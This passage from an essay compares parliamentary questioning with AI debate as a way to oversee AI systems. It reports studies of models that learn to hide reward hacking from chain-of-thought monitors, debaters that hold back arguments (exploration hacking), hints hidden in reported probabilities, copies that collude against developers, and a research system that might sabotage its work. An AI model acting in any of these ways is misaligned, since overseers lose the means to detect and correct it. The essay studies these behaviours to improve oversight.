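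For years New Zealand's Speakers interpreted the rule loosely. A 2001 ruling accepted that a minister might address a question without answering it adequately, and held that the Speaker couldn't judge whether an answer was adequate. Lockwood Smith rejected this interpretation when he became Speaker. He explained in *The Speakership* (2011) that the rule requires an answer, and that the public-interest exception would be pointless if ministers could avoid answering anyway.

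Smith sorted questions into three groups and treated each differently:

- If a question was really a political statement, the minister could respond with another.
- If it asked for an opinion, no particular answer was correct, so the minister only had to stay on the subject.
- If it was a clear, concise request for information, the minister had to answer unless the public interest prevented it.

This resembles Bull's method of coding answers, which begins by identifying what sort of answer a question calls for. It also gives members a reason to ask better questions, because a loaded question loses the Speaker's protection.

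Smith reported that answers became much more informative, that departments prepared more material for ministers, and that members saw the benefit of shorter questions. But he was judging his own reform and gave no counts. He had also clamped down on points of order and on documents that members tabled to score political points, which helped cut question time from about 100 minutes to an hour. Any improvement in the answers may be partly due to the calmer chamber. Researchers could test his claim by coding New Zealand answers from before and after the change.

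A later Speaker, Gerry Brownlee, was more cautious. In December 2023 he ruled that ministers must make a reasonable attempt to give an informative answer, but that the Speaker can't force them to. When an answer is clearly inadequate, the usual remedy is to allow more supplementary questions, according to RNZ's *Parliament's Speaker has outlined his approach to Question Time* (2023). RNZ also quotes an existing ruling that leaves it to the minister to decide whether an answer would be in the public interest, so a minister who wants to avoid a question decides whether the main exception to the requirement applies.

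British ministers don't risk even the extra questions, because the Speaker has no power over the content of their answers. In April 2026 the Conservative MP Edward Leigh complained in the Commons that the prime minister kept answering questions by talking about the Opposition's policies, a habit he also criticised in *The PM should make some effort to answer questions put to him!* (2026). Prime ministers sometimes ask questions of their own instead. Shephard and Braby found that in his first year Cameron asked the opposition about one question for every 1,000 words he spoke. May and Blair asked one for every 3,571, and Brown one for every 4,762.

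None of these sources measures New Zealand and British answers in the same way, so it isn't clear how much the duty achieves. Smith's account makes it plausible that a determined Speaker can improve answers to simple factual questions. Brownlee's ruling suggests the effect could disappear when the next Speaker takes a different view.

An AI debate could enforce a duty to answer more easily than a legislature can, because it ends with a verdict. Designers can tell the judge to count an unanswered question against the debater, which gives the opponent a reason to point it out. Smith's three groups suggest limiting this penalty to questions that have a fair answer. If the judge penalised every non-answer, debaters could win by asking questions that have no fair answer, which opposition leaders sometimes ask.

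### Documents and verified quotations

Even a full answer may be false, so questioners need something to check it against. Documents were decisive when the House of Commons Committee of Privileges investigated what Johnson had told MPs about gatherings in Downing Street during the pandemic. According to its report, *Matter referred on 21 April 2022* (2023), the committee used emails, WhatsApp messages, official photographs and signed statements from people who were there. It ignored hearsay, and its members visited No. 10 to see the rooms.

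Johnson maintained that one of the gatherings, held in the garden on 20 May 2020, had been essential for work. The committee had the invitation emailed to about 200 people, which included the words "bring your own booze". Johnson also denied that No. 10 had done too little to keep people apart at some gatherings, but official photographs showed them standing close together. Without the email and photographs, MPs would have had to weigh his recollection against other people's.

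Most of this material belonged to the government, and the committee took a long time to persuade it to hand over unredacted copies. The committee described Johnson's release of his own WhatsApp messages as highly restrictive. In the Horizon case, where the Post Office kept its files, MPs had no such evidence when they needed it. A body under scrutiny can greatly weaken a power to demand documents by deciding what to release and when.

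In AI debate, software can check a quotation against the source text and mark it as genuine, as it did in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. That way, the judge doesn't have to trust either debater about the wording. Both debaters in that experiment had the whole text, so if one quoted half a sentence, the other could quote the rest, which an MP with a redacted document can't do.

Two experiments suggest that access to the source matters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a judge who could read the whole story was far more accurate than one who only heard a debate about it. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic against a judge that could check very little, the critic often invented quotations. Software that verified quotations would have stopped this particular tactic. Neither experiment compared otherwise identical debates with and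 without verification, so they are only indirect evidence for a verification rule.

Genuine quotations can also mislead. If a debater surrounds a false conclusion with them, the judge might trust the conclusion too readily, as may have happened in the test described in *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*. The judge still needs the opponent to show what the quotations leave out.

### Holding a speaker to earlier statements

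Documents can establish what someone wrote or did, but speakers can still change their account of what they meant. The House of Commons Committee of Privileges found that Johnson had tried to reinterpret his statements to MPs to avoid their plain meaning. For example, he argued that imperfect social distancing was acceptable even where No. 10 had taken no other precautions, and that boosting morale was a lawful reason for a gathering.

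To test these readings, the committee checked what Johnson had said about the rules while they were in force. On 11 May 2020, nine days before the garden gathering, he told the Commons that people should be limiting contact with others. He had no reason then to prefer a looser reading, so that statement is better evidence of how he understood the rules than anything he said in 2023. The committee then questioned him on each disputed point in person and under oath.

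US committees can do something similar by questioning a witness in a sworn deposition, then again in a public hearing, and comparing the two accounts. This works best if the witness doesn't know during the deposition which details will matter later.

AI debate can achieve that more reliably because AI systems can be copied. Barnes and Christiano proposed letting a debater question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. Suppose one debater argues that patients can take a new drug without monitoring because it is safe. That follows only if "safe" means free of serious side effects. When the opponent produces evidence of side effects, the first debater replies that "safe" meant only that nobody had died.

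The opponent can now ask the saved copy what "safe" means. The copy was saved before the next objection was raised, so it can't choose a definition to fit that objection. If it answers "no serious side effects", the evidence refutes the claim. If it answers "no deaths", the claim may be true, but it no longer shows that patients can do without monitoring. A debater could prepare by settling on one definition beforehand, but it would then have to keep to it, which is the purpose of the rule.

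The case for questioning saved copies rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Questioning them also does not address the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a debater can be consistent about an argument whose error neither side can locate.

### Penalties for misleading

On 1 December 2021, Johnson evaded Starmer's question by replying that No. 10 had followed all the guidance. This turned out to be risky, because a single breach anywhere in the building would make the statement false. The House of Commons Committee of Privileges could therefore look well beyond the event Starmer had raised. It concentrated on six gatherings. Johnson had attended five of them and had only briefly been near the sixth, the one on 18 December 2020 that Starmer had asked about.

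The process was slow. According to the Institute for Government, the House passed Starmer's motion to refer the matter to the committee in April 2022, after police had issued fines over events in Downing Street. The committee found against Johnson in June 2023, more than 18 months after the original answer. By then he had spoken in the House about No. 10's compliance with Covid rules more than 30 times.

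The committee had provisionally decided to recommend a suspension long enough to let Johnson's constituents petition for a by-election. On 9 June 2023, after seeing its conclusions, he announced that he was resigning as an MP and publicly attacked the inquiry. The committee then said he would have deserved a 90-day suspension, partly for that attack, and recommended denying him the pass that former members usually get. Since he was no longer prime minister or an MP, the penalty came too late to make his answers as prime minister more truthful.

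The inquiry shows that MPs can check and punish a false statement made at question time, though it can't show whether later ministers will be more honest as a result. It depended on leaks, police fines and a House willing to investigate a serving prime minister, and for many false statements at least one of these is probably missing.

The House of Commons Committee of Privileges saw no basis for the further worry that fear of punishment could make ministers less candid. It pointed out that ministers routinely make honest mistakes and correct them, and that the House treats this as normal. Contempt requires something worse, such as misleading MPs deliberately or recklessly, or failing to correct a misleading statement. The committee also counted refusing to answer legitimate questions as contempt, so in principle ministers can't avoid punishment by saying less.

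In practice, ministers are much safer saying less. Theresa May didn't explicitly answer most of Jeremy Corbyn's questions and ran little risk of an inquiry, while Amber Rudd resigned over a clear answer that turned out to be wrong.

In AI debate, the basic penalty for misleading the judge is losing, which happens far sooner and more often than a parliamentary inquiry. But the judge can only penalise misleading answers it detects, and training may teach a system to mislead in ways the judge misses.

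### When a penalty teaches concealment

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model failed to mention 36.4% of the shortcuts it took, up from 11.2%.

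*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while mentioning them less. In a comparable run without visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the main reason to think the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

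Rough arithmetic shows how misleading the 61% figure could have been. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, it would have taken 126 by the end and left 46 unmentioned. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so most of the drop in shortcut talk must have come from something else, such as the model using fewer telltale words each time. Hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who tracked only the telltale words would have thought the penalty was working.

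Dragan and Popa gave this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to protect it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments on small artificial tasks in which researchers penalised a model only for admitting in its final output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning as well.

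In AI debate, the danger would be greatest if the opponent or judge could read a debater's private reasoning during training. An opponent that found "this step may be wrong" would quote it and win, and the debater would learn not to write such things. Designers could hide the reasoning from the opponent and the judge and keep it for separate monitoring, although the research note suggests that some concealment might still develop.

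Emails and WhatsApp messages served a similar purpose in the Johnson inquiry. They were useful partly because people hadn't written them for a committee to read. Officials who expect such an inquiry may write less down, as presidents had reason to do after the Watergate tapes.

The Commons treats a minister who promptly corrects a mistake very differently from one whose mistake is exposed by others, a safeguard that Google's accidental penalty lacked. A debate could copy this by penalizing a debater less for a claim it withdraws than for one its opponent refutes.

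## Is cooperative inquiry better than adversarial questioning?

A debater that is penalized little for withdrawing a mistake has less reason to defend it. Some researchers would go further and remove the contest altogether, arguing that people who want to win hold back anything that helps the other side. A minister gains nothing by telling an opponent about a problem the opponent hasn't found, nor does the opponent by admitting that a policy works. Investigators who share a goal can volunteer awkward facts, ask questions without knowing the answers, and drop a point once someone has settled it.

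Alexander Butterfield's disclosure of the Watergate tapes fits this view quite well. It came in a private interview with staff from both parties.

### Committees that try to agree

British select committees come fairly close to this model, because their members try to agree on a single report across party lines. Agreement also makes criticism of a minister more credible, because party advantage can't easily explain why members of the minister's own party would sign it.

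Meg Russell and Meghan Benton tried to measure what these reports achieve. Their project covered seven departmental committees and included more than 50 interviews with people in parliament and government, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*. Between 1997 and 2010, select committees addressed about 19,000 recommendations and conclusions to central government. The government took up around two-fifths of the recommendations, according to an estimate from Russell and Benton's article in *Parliamentary Affairs*, cited in Civil Service World's *The increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees*.

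That is a respectable rate, but it is an imperfect measure of influence. A department may accept a recommendation because it had already planned the change, and a committee can raise its success rate by asking for less. The figure also leaves out anything a department fixed before the report appeared. Without an adversarial comparison, it can't show that agreement caused the success.

The LSE GV314 Group, in *UK parliamentary select committees*, quotes an official who said that ministers see committee reports as the work of "a bunch of serious people who think about these things". The group surveyed 919 people who had given evidence to Commons or Lords committees to find out whether the committees deserved this reputation. Of those who had appeared in person, 10% agreed that members used the questioning to score political points, 58% disagreed, and 25% thought members had fixed ideas.

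Opinions depended partly on whether witnesses liked the result:

| What witnesses said about the hearing | Agreed with the report | Disagreed or were neutral |
|---|---|---|
| They could get their points across | 92% | 80% |
| Members scored political points | 5% | 20% |
| Members had fixed ideas | 14% | 42% |
| Members had a good grasp of the issues | 51% | 34% |

Even among witnesses who agreed with the report, only about half thought the members understood the subject well. A committee can have goodwill and still lack the knowledge to ask good questions or recognise a bad answer.

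The survey left out ministers and civil servants because the group wanted to study how committees gather evidence rather than how they hold the government to account. It therefore covers mostly witnesses who had little to hide. The Commons select committee that heard from the Post Office in 2015 didn't get the truth about Horizon.

Hostility also has drawbacks, since a department that expects an attack has little reason to share its doubts. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* reports complaints that committees and departments too often treated each other as "the enemy", and describes a particularly unproductive relationship between the Ministry of Defence and the Defence Committee.

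### Does consensus improve the discussion?

In consensus systems such as Switzerland's, the main parties govern together, while in Britain one party usually governs and another tries to replace it. *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005) found better discussion in consensus systems, in private debates and on less divisive issues. The main improvement was greater respect between members.

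These studies use the Discourse Quality Index, in which coders score each contribution for how well the speaker justifies claims, whether they appeal to the common good, and how they treat opposing arguments. Bächtiger and Lindell used it to compare a Swiss committee's closed-door discussion of a constitutional article on language with debates from Switzerland, Germany, the US and the UK.

| | Swiss committee | Debates in four countries |
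|---|---|---|
| Contributions with sophisticated or in-depth justification | 53% | 39% |
| Contributions with explicit respect for opposing arguments | 26% | 12% |
| Contributions showing no respect | 10% | 24% |

Bächtiger and Lindell chose the Swiss committee as a best case. It met in private to discuss a subject that didn't divide the parties much, and its members wanted a solution that every language group could accept. The other debates included ones on abortion and economic policy. So the gap shows the effect that favourable conditions can have together, but we can't tell from it how much comes from consensus.

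More seriously, the index doesn't measure truth. A polite, carefully reasoned argument from a false premise would score well. The question that led Butterfield to reveal the tapes contained no argument, so it would have earned little credit for justification. Steiner and colleagues found that better discussion made almost no difference to how egalitarian the decisions were, but they did not test whether the participants ended up with more accurate beliefs.

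That test is now more practical. *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2025) found that language models given 25 to 50 examples can apply the index about as reliably as human coders. Researchers could score hearings on subjects where the facts later came out, and check whether the higher-scoring hearings had come closer to those facts.

### When a majority would rather not know

A cooperative inquiry needs members who want to know the answer. If the government's supporters hold most of the seats, they can decline to investigate, or refuse to sign a report that discloses more than they want. The wish for a unanimous report gives them extra bargaining power, because the other members may drop a finding to win their agreement.

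Germany limits this danger by letting a minority start an inquiry. According to the Bundestag's account of minority rights, the chamber must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. The chamber's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2016), explains that the committee can question witnesses and experts and have courts and public authorities investigate further for it.

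A rule that lets a quarter of members demand an inquiry only helps an opposition that holds a quarter of the seats. After the 2013 election, Germany's two largest political groups governed together, and the Greens and the Left held less than a quarter of the seats between them. *Zur Auffälligkeit von Themen bei der Einsetzung von PUAs* (Radojevic, 2016) describes the exception they asked for and got, which let 120 members, about a fifth of the chamber, demand an inquiry. Three of the five committees of inquiry in that parliament began at the minority's request. But the opposition had needed the majority's consent to get the lower threshold, so its right to an inquiry was least secure when the government had a very large majority.

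In Britain, by contrast, the inquiry into what Boris Johnson had told MPs needed approval from the House of Commons, where his own party had a majority. Under the German rule, an opposition with a quarter of the seats could have opened the inquiry without the majority's support.

The rule determines who can start an inquiry, but members are free to cooperate once it begins. A committee that works by consensus may therefore still need an opponent to set it up.

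### Who should do the questioning?

Legal scholars have made a similar comparison between adversarial procedure, in which the opposing parties find and present the evidence, and inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral judge or investigator gathers most of it.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues compared inquisitorial and adversarial questioning in a laboratory experiment published in 2000, to see which was better at revealing a fact that one party wanted to hide. Inquisitorial questioning worked better when only that party knew the fact, while adversarial questioning worked better when the other party had a clue about it.

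An opponent without a clue can only guess what to ask about. Yvette Cooper had a clue from a union leader when she asked Amber Rudd about removal targets. An MP without one might do better to ask an auditor to investigate the ministry. But an auditor without access to the files would be stuck too, and real disputes are much messier than laboratory ones.

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) examines cases in which the decisive fact stays hidden. It tests an idea from Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure does better even when the judge is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from putting the burden of proof on the right party.

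Suppose a minister's claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the minister can prove it 80% of the time. If it is false, the opposition can disprove it only 20% of the time. When neither side offers proof, the claim is probably false, because the minister could usually have proved a true one. A judge who then rules against the minister is wrong only when the claim is true and the minister has no proof, which happens in 10% of all cases.

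Now suppose a neutral investigator finds the truth half the time, the average of the two parties' chances, and otherwise learns nothing and has to guess. The investigator is wrong 25% of the time. Adversarial questioning does better because a well-informed minister's silence is a clue. In this example, the advantage disappears if the two parties are equally well informed, as debaters in AI debate usually are.

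A neutral investigator can avoid giving extreme cases too much weight, but may miss them altogether. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a judge who relies on the most favourable evidence from each side and an investigator who takes the average of a sample, and neither method is always better. Suppose a government has ten building projects, nine on time and one 20 months late, so the average delay is two months. The minister presents a project that is on time and the opposition presents the late one. A judge who splits the difference concludes that projects run ten months late. But an investigator who visits three projects at random has a 70% chance of missing the late one and reporting no delay.

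So opponents are good at finding the worst case but bad at showing how typical it is. Cross-examination can mislead in another way. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models a questioner who tries to persuade the court that the other side is hiding something. In the model, this makes the court's decisions worse when there are no safeguards.

### Two AI systems looking for an agreed answer

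*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a cooperative alternative to debate. Two language models first answered the same questions independently. The researchers kept only the questions on which the models disagreed and one of them was right, then compared two ways of continuing.

In their version of debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, the models shared the goal of finding the right answer:

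1. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
2. It reconsiders how confident it is.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other model's, and explains why.
4. The discussion ends when they agree, or after five rounds.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The 620 very hard multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 subjects; and Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Without help, they were right about 20% of the time.

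| Models giving advice | Better adviser alone | Judge reads two separate arguments | Judge reads a debate | Judge reads disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

On average, disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points. It did better in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judge and question set, and the gain was statistically significant in eight of those ten.

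Discussion looks less effective when compared with trusting the better model in each pair, a strategy that would have been right 64.6% of the time. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better when they read two separate arguments than when they read a discussion. The models often talked each other into the wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude started with the right answer on 64% of the questions, but after it talked to GPT-4o, the judges were right on only about 38%.

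Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, on questions chosen so that each model started out right about half the time, which means that always trusting one model would give about 50% accuracy. Averaged over the twelve combinations, judges scored about 59% after disagreement resolution and 42% after debate. So the discussion brought the models closer to the truth by more than picking the stronger model could explain.

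However, the judge did very little. When the models agreed, as they nearly always did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% mostly measures how often two models can correct each other. That is useful, but a judge that accepts almost every answer they agree on provides little oversight.

Debate also had an unusual handicap in this experiment, because a model that realised it was wrong still had to defend its answer. Irving and colleagues' original proposal lets debaters agree, and the critic in Elasky's experiments could also agree. Some of the gain may come from letting models concede, which they can do without sharing a goal.

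With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict itself.

### What if one participant only pretends to cooperate?

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason honestly. They say a fundamentally dishonest model would be a similar problem for both methods. Judging by their figures, though, it could be a bigger problem for disagreement resolution.

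Suppose a dishonest model never stops arguing for a wrong answer, while its honest partner starts with the right one. The honest model only has to give in once for the discussion to end in a false agreement. Kimi K2 Thinking, the steadiest of the four models, still gave up the right answer about 27% of the time in a given round. If that rate applied in every round, it would hold out for all five rounds only about one time in five. Once the models agreed on the wrong answer, the judge would almost always accept it. In the debates, even the small judges were right about half the time.

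This is a rough estimate. The rounds aren't independent, since a model that has already resisted an argument may be surer of its answer. The partner in these experiments was sincere, and a practised liar might do better or might reveal that it was lying. Jiang and colleagues found that varying how persuasive and how sycophantic the models were made little difference, but they didn't test a model that was trying to deceive.

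Training could create the problem even if the models start out honest. If both models earn a reward whenever the judge accepts their answer, and the judge accepts whatever they agree on, the easiest strategy is to agree quickly. In debate, the zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this.

Developers could add a safeguard similar to the German minority right by letting the two models cooperate, then rewarding a third model for finding an error in their agreed answer. The third model would need to be capable enough to find errors, and the judge would still have to check its objection.

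### When each form works better

Cooperation is better when nobody in the group gains from a wrong answer and the members know different things. It also suits a judge who can't follow an argument between experts, provided there is independent evidence that the experts are honest. A select committee working out how to improve a service can often meet these conditions, but a committee investigating whether a minister lied usually can't.

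An opponent helps when someone wants to hide the answer and the questioner has a lead to follow. An opponent also helps when evidence takes a lot of effort to find, because advocates who are paid to win may search harder, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts. But the judge must be able to check what the opponent finds, and should see a neutral sample of cases before treating one bad case as typical.

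When only the person being questioned knows a fact, a neutral investigator with access to the records is likely to do better than friendly or hostile questioning. The opposition's most useful power may then be the right to demand such an investigation.

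## Where does the comparison with AI debate break down?

No published study appears to have tested whether findings about legislatures hold for AI debate. Researchers usually compare AI debate to a court, and they use the comparison to explain the idea rather than as evidence for it. Any prediction about AI debaters based on how MPs behave is therefore an inference, and some differences between the two settings weaken it.

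### Equal debaters

Ministers usually know more than the MPs who question them, but both AI debaters can have the same documents and abilities. This equality makes debate safer, because judges tend to side with the stronger speaker. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* describes a test in which AI models argued legal cases before 20 AI judges. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the more extreme contests.

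Designers of AI debates can also decide who speaks last. At question time, the minister replies to each question and so speaks last in each exchange. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), AI debaters took turns before an AI judge, and the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings. If both sides write their speeches at the same time, neither gets this advantage.

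Two copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so if one can't detect an error, the other probably can't either. Rival parties at least have different advisers.

### A reward that depends on the verdict

A debater's reward, unlike a politician's, can depend on the verdict alone. This should make debate safer, as long as a debater has to answer its opponent to win. Elasky and colleagues abandoned an early design in which two models each proposed an answer and the judge scored each model only on the quality of its final answer. The models had no incentive to engage with each other, like committee members who use their five minutes of questioning to give separate speeches.

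Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different true arguments can win the same debate, so even when the verdict is correct, a debater can pick the ones that also serve some other purpose. They show this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate, in which a debater reports probabilities that must be accurate to within a small margin.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the true probability is 50%. The debater can safely report either 49.5% or 50.5%, and its choice can carry a hint about something unrelated to the question. Each hint is tiny, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking whether a debater's reports keep erring in the same direction.

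Ministers also mislead people with carefully chosen facts, so AI debate is not clearly riskier than question time in this respect. But developers can't assume that a debate was harmless just because the verdict was right.

### Practice on questions with known answers

Researchers can repeat a debate thousands of times on questions they already know the answers to, changing one thing at a time. Feinstein couldn't do this with congressional hearings. This makes debate much easier to test than a hearing, and safer if developers act on the results.

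The benefit of debate is smallest on questions without known answers, where people need it most. Buhl and colleagues warn that a judge's accuracy in a subject like mathematics may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the verdict.

### Debaters that can't refuse to attend

A Commons committee can't compel a minister to appear, whereas a developer can make a model take part in every debate. But the model may still perform below its ability, and it could hide a good counterargument by never using it in training.

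Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and they don't yet know how to rule it out reliably. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the opponent can't learn to win much more often, that is some evidence that the frozen debater wasn't holding back.

AI debate is therefore better than legislative questioning at securing attendance, but it may not be better at securing candour. A committee knows when a minister turns down an invitation, whereas a judge has no way to notice a counterargument that neither debater makes.

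### Training finds the judge's weaknesses

Suppose a judge gets 5% of debates wrong. If the mistakes are random, they help honest and dishonest debaters about equally and average out over many rounds. But if the judge goes wrong whenever a speaker uses impressive jargon, debaters will learn to use jargon all the time, and the judge will soon be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Politicians have far fewer chances to practise, so this is probably the most serious way AI debate is riskier than legislative scrutiny.

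Human judges do have weaknesses of this kind. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to bias how people read the rest. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

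The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent could point out the trick. They also used only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, but training would select for successful tricks in a similar way, over many more attempts.

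Persuading a judge of the truth may be harder to learn than recognizing it. In experiments on debate training, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic directly. The critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

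*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives another, theoretical reason to worry about small flaws in a judge. It finds that when the judge isn't fully reliable, what a system learns through debate can lose accuracy out of proportion to the judge's errors.

### Would more judges help?

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges whose majority was right 72% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

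Human judges may gain more from voting than from discussion. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues combined human judges' verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss a debate before giving their final answers did not improve accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a related research question, which is whether giving more weight to confident human ratings would improve training.

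Variety among AI judges mattered more than how many there were. Panels of seven different AI judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed a debate, while panels made up of copies of one model didn't improve. When three copies had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. A legislature already has some of this variety, because the voters, journalists and MPs who judge a minister disagree about many things.

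### Allowing for errors that nobody can locate

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, has suggested a way to handle systematic human error. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small, known share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, the opponent, may choose a limited set of questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. Alice, the debater he opposes, wins only if her argument still holds after those replacements.

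Suppose the human judges could be asked 10,000 possible questions and would answer at most 1% of them wrongly. Bob can change up to 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a majority of 600 answers, and 500 support her, she still has 400 after Bob changes 100. If her case depends on only 50 answers, Bob can change them all, and she loses even if she is right.

In practice, Bob couldn't list his choices for every possible question. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it about each question as it comes up. The judge can also test the copy on randomly chosen questions to check it doesn't reject too many.

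It is unclear which set of questions the 1% should refer to. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally deal with but wrong about most of the strange questions that trained debaters lead them to. The limit also puts true claims on narrow subjects at risk, because all the relevant questions might fit within Bob's allowance. The guarantee assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The proposal is useful mainly because it rewards arguments that don't depend on a few human judgements.

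### Copies that cooperate with each other

Government MPs ask ministers "helpful" questions because both want the government to succeed. Two copies of the same AI model might also share an interest, such as hiding a flaw from their developers. The zero-sum reward in AI debate is supposed to prevent this.

There is some evidence that telling a critic to concede works, at least at first. Kenton and colleagues used one model as both solver and critic, and told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did late in training, because the reward had overridden the instruction.

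In another experiment, both sides were told to mislead a weakened judge, the solver by giving wrong answers and the critic by defending them. At first the critic often missed obvious errors or accepted bad mathematics, much as a friendly MP might. With training, the solver went back to solving problems correctly and became about as accurate as in an ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing errors that the judge believed.

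The researchers describe this as a fairly mild test. The models were told to mislead, but they had no lasting goal that they would give up reward to protect. A system with such a goal might behave differently. Buhl and colleagues note that copies might coordinate without communicating, because they would make the same choices. They also worry that an AI model standing in for the human judge could cooperate with the debaters.

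In a legislature, party colleagues still face opponents from another party. If both AI debaters are copies of the same model, there may be no real opposition between them, which makes debate riskier than questioning in a legislature unless the reward is strong enough to create opposition. Using models from different developers might help, though models can share errors even when their developers don't cooperate.

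### Do models argue better for what they believe?

AI debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but most experiments assign debaters a false answer without checking whether they believe it. In their October 2025 study, Carro and colleagues first measured what four models believed about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 on which all four models stayed consistent across wordings. The models then debated both sides before a weaker AI judge.

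All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which the researchers take as support for debate's central assumption. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more. A judge who rewards well-made arguments could therefore favor insincere ones.

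The persuasion result has another possible explanation. On a typical question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing, so it seems to have had leanings of its own. If the debaters tended to share those leanings, they would have won more often when arguing for their own beliefs, even if sincerity made no difference.

When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's beliefs, the model often chose to defend the position the judge would prefer. Politicians do the same with voters, and this is a problem for debates in which the systems choose their own answers. But the questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether true claims beat false ones.

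### No press and no leaks

People outside the committees helped to correct the record by leaking a memo in the Amber Rudd case and by going to court in the Horizon case. None of them needed permission from the organisation they exposed.

An AI debate in training has no equivalent of the former colleagues who might tell a journalist that a witness misled a legislature. If the judge accepts a false answer, the system earns a reward and the next debate begins. Nobody outside the company is likely to read the exchange. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that constrain people don't constrain AI systems.

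This makes debate riskier, but a developer can save every word of every debate, whereas ministers hold many conversations that nobody records. An outside auditor could recheck a random sample of old verdicts as better evidence or stronger judges became available. Developers would have to give the auditor access, and ministers have often resisted giving outsiders that kind of access.

### What debate has to be combined with

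*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows how much besides debate would have to work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI system that is slightly more capable than people, does AI research inside a company, and might sabotage that research.

The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. A version of the system trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

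The argument for safety has four steps:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
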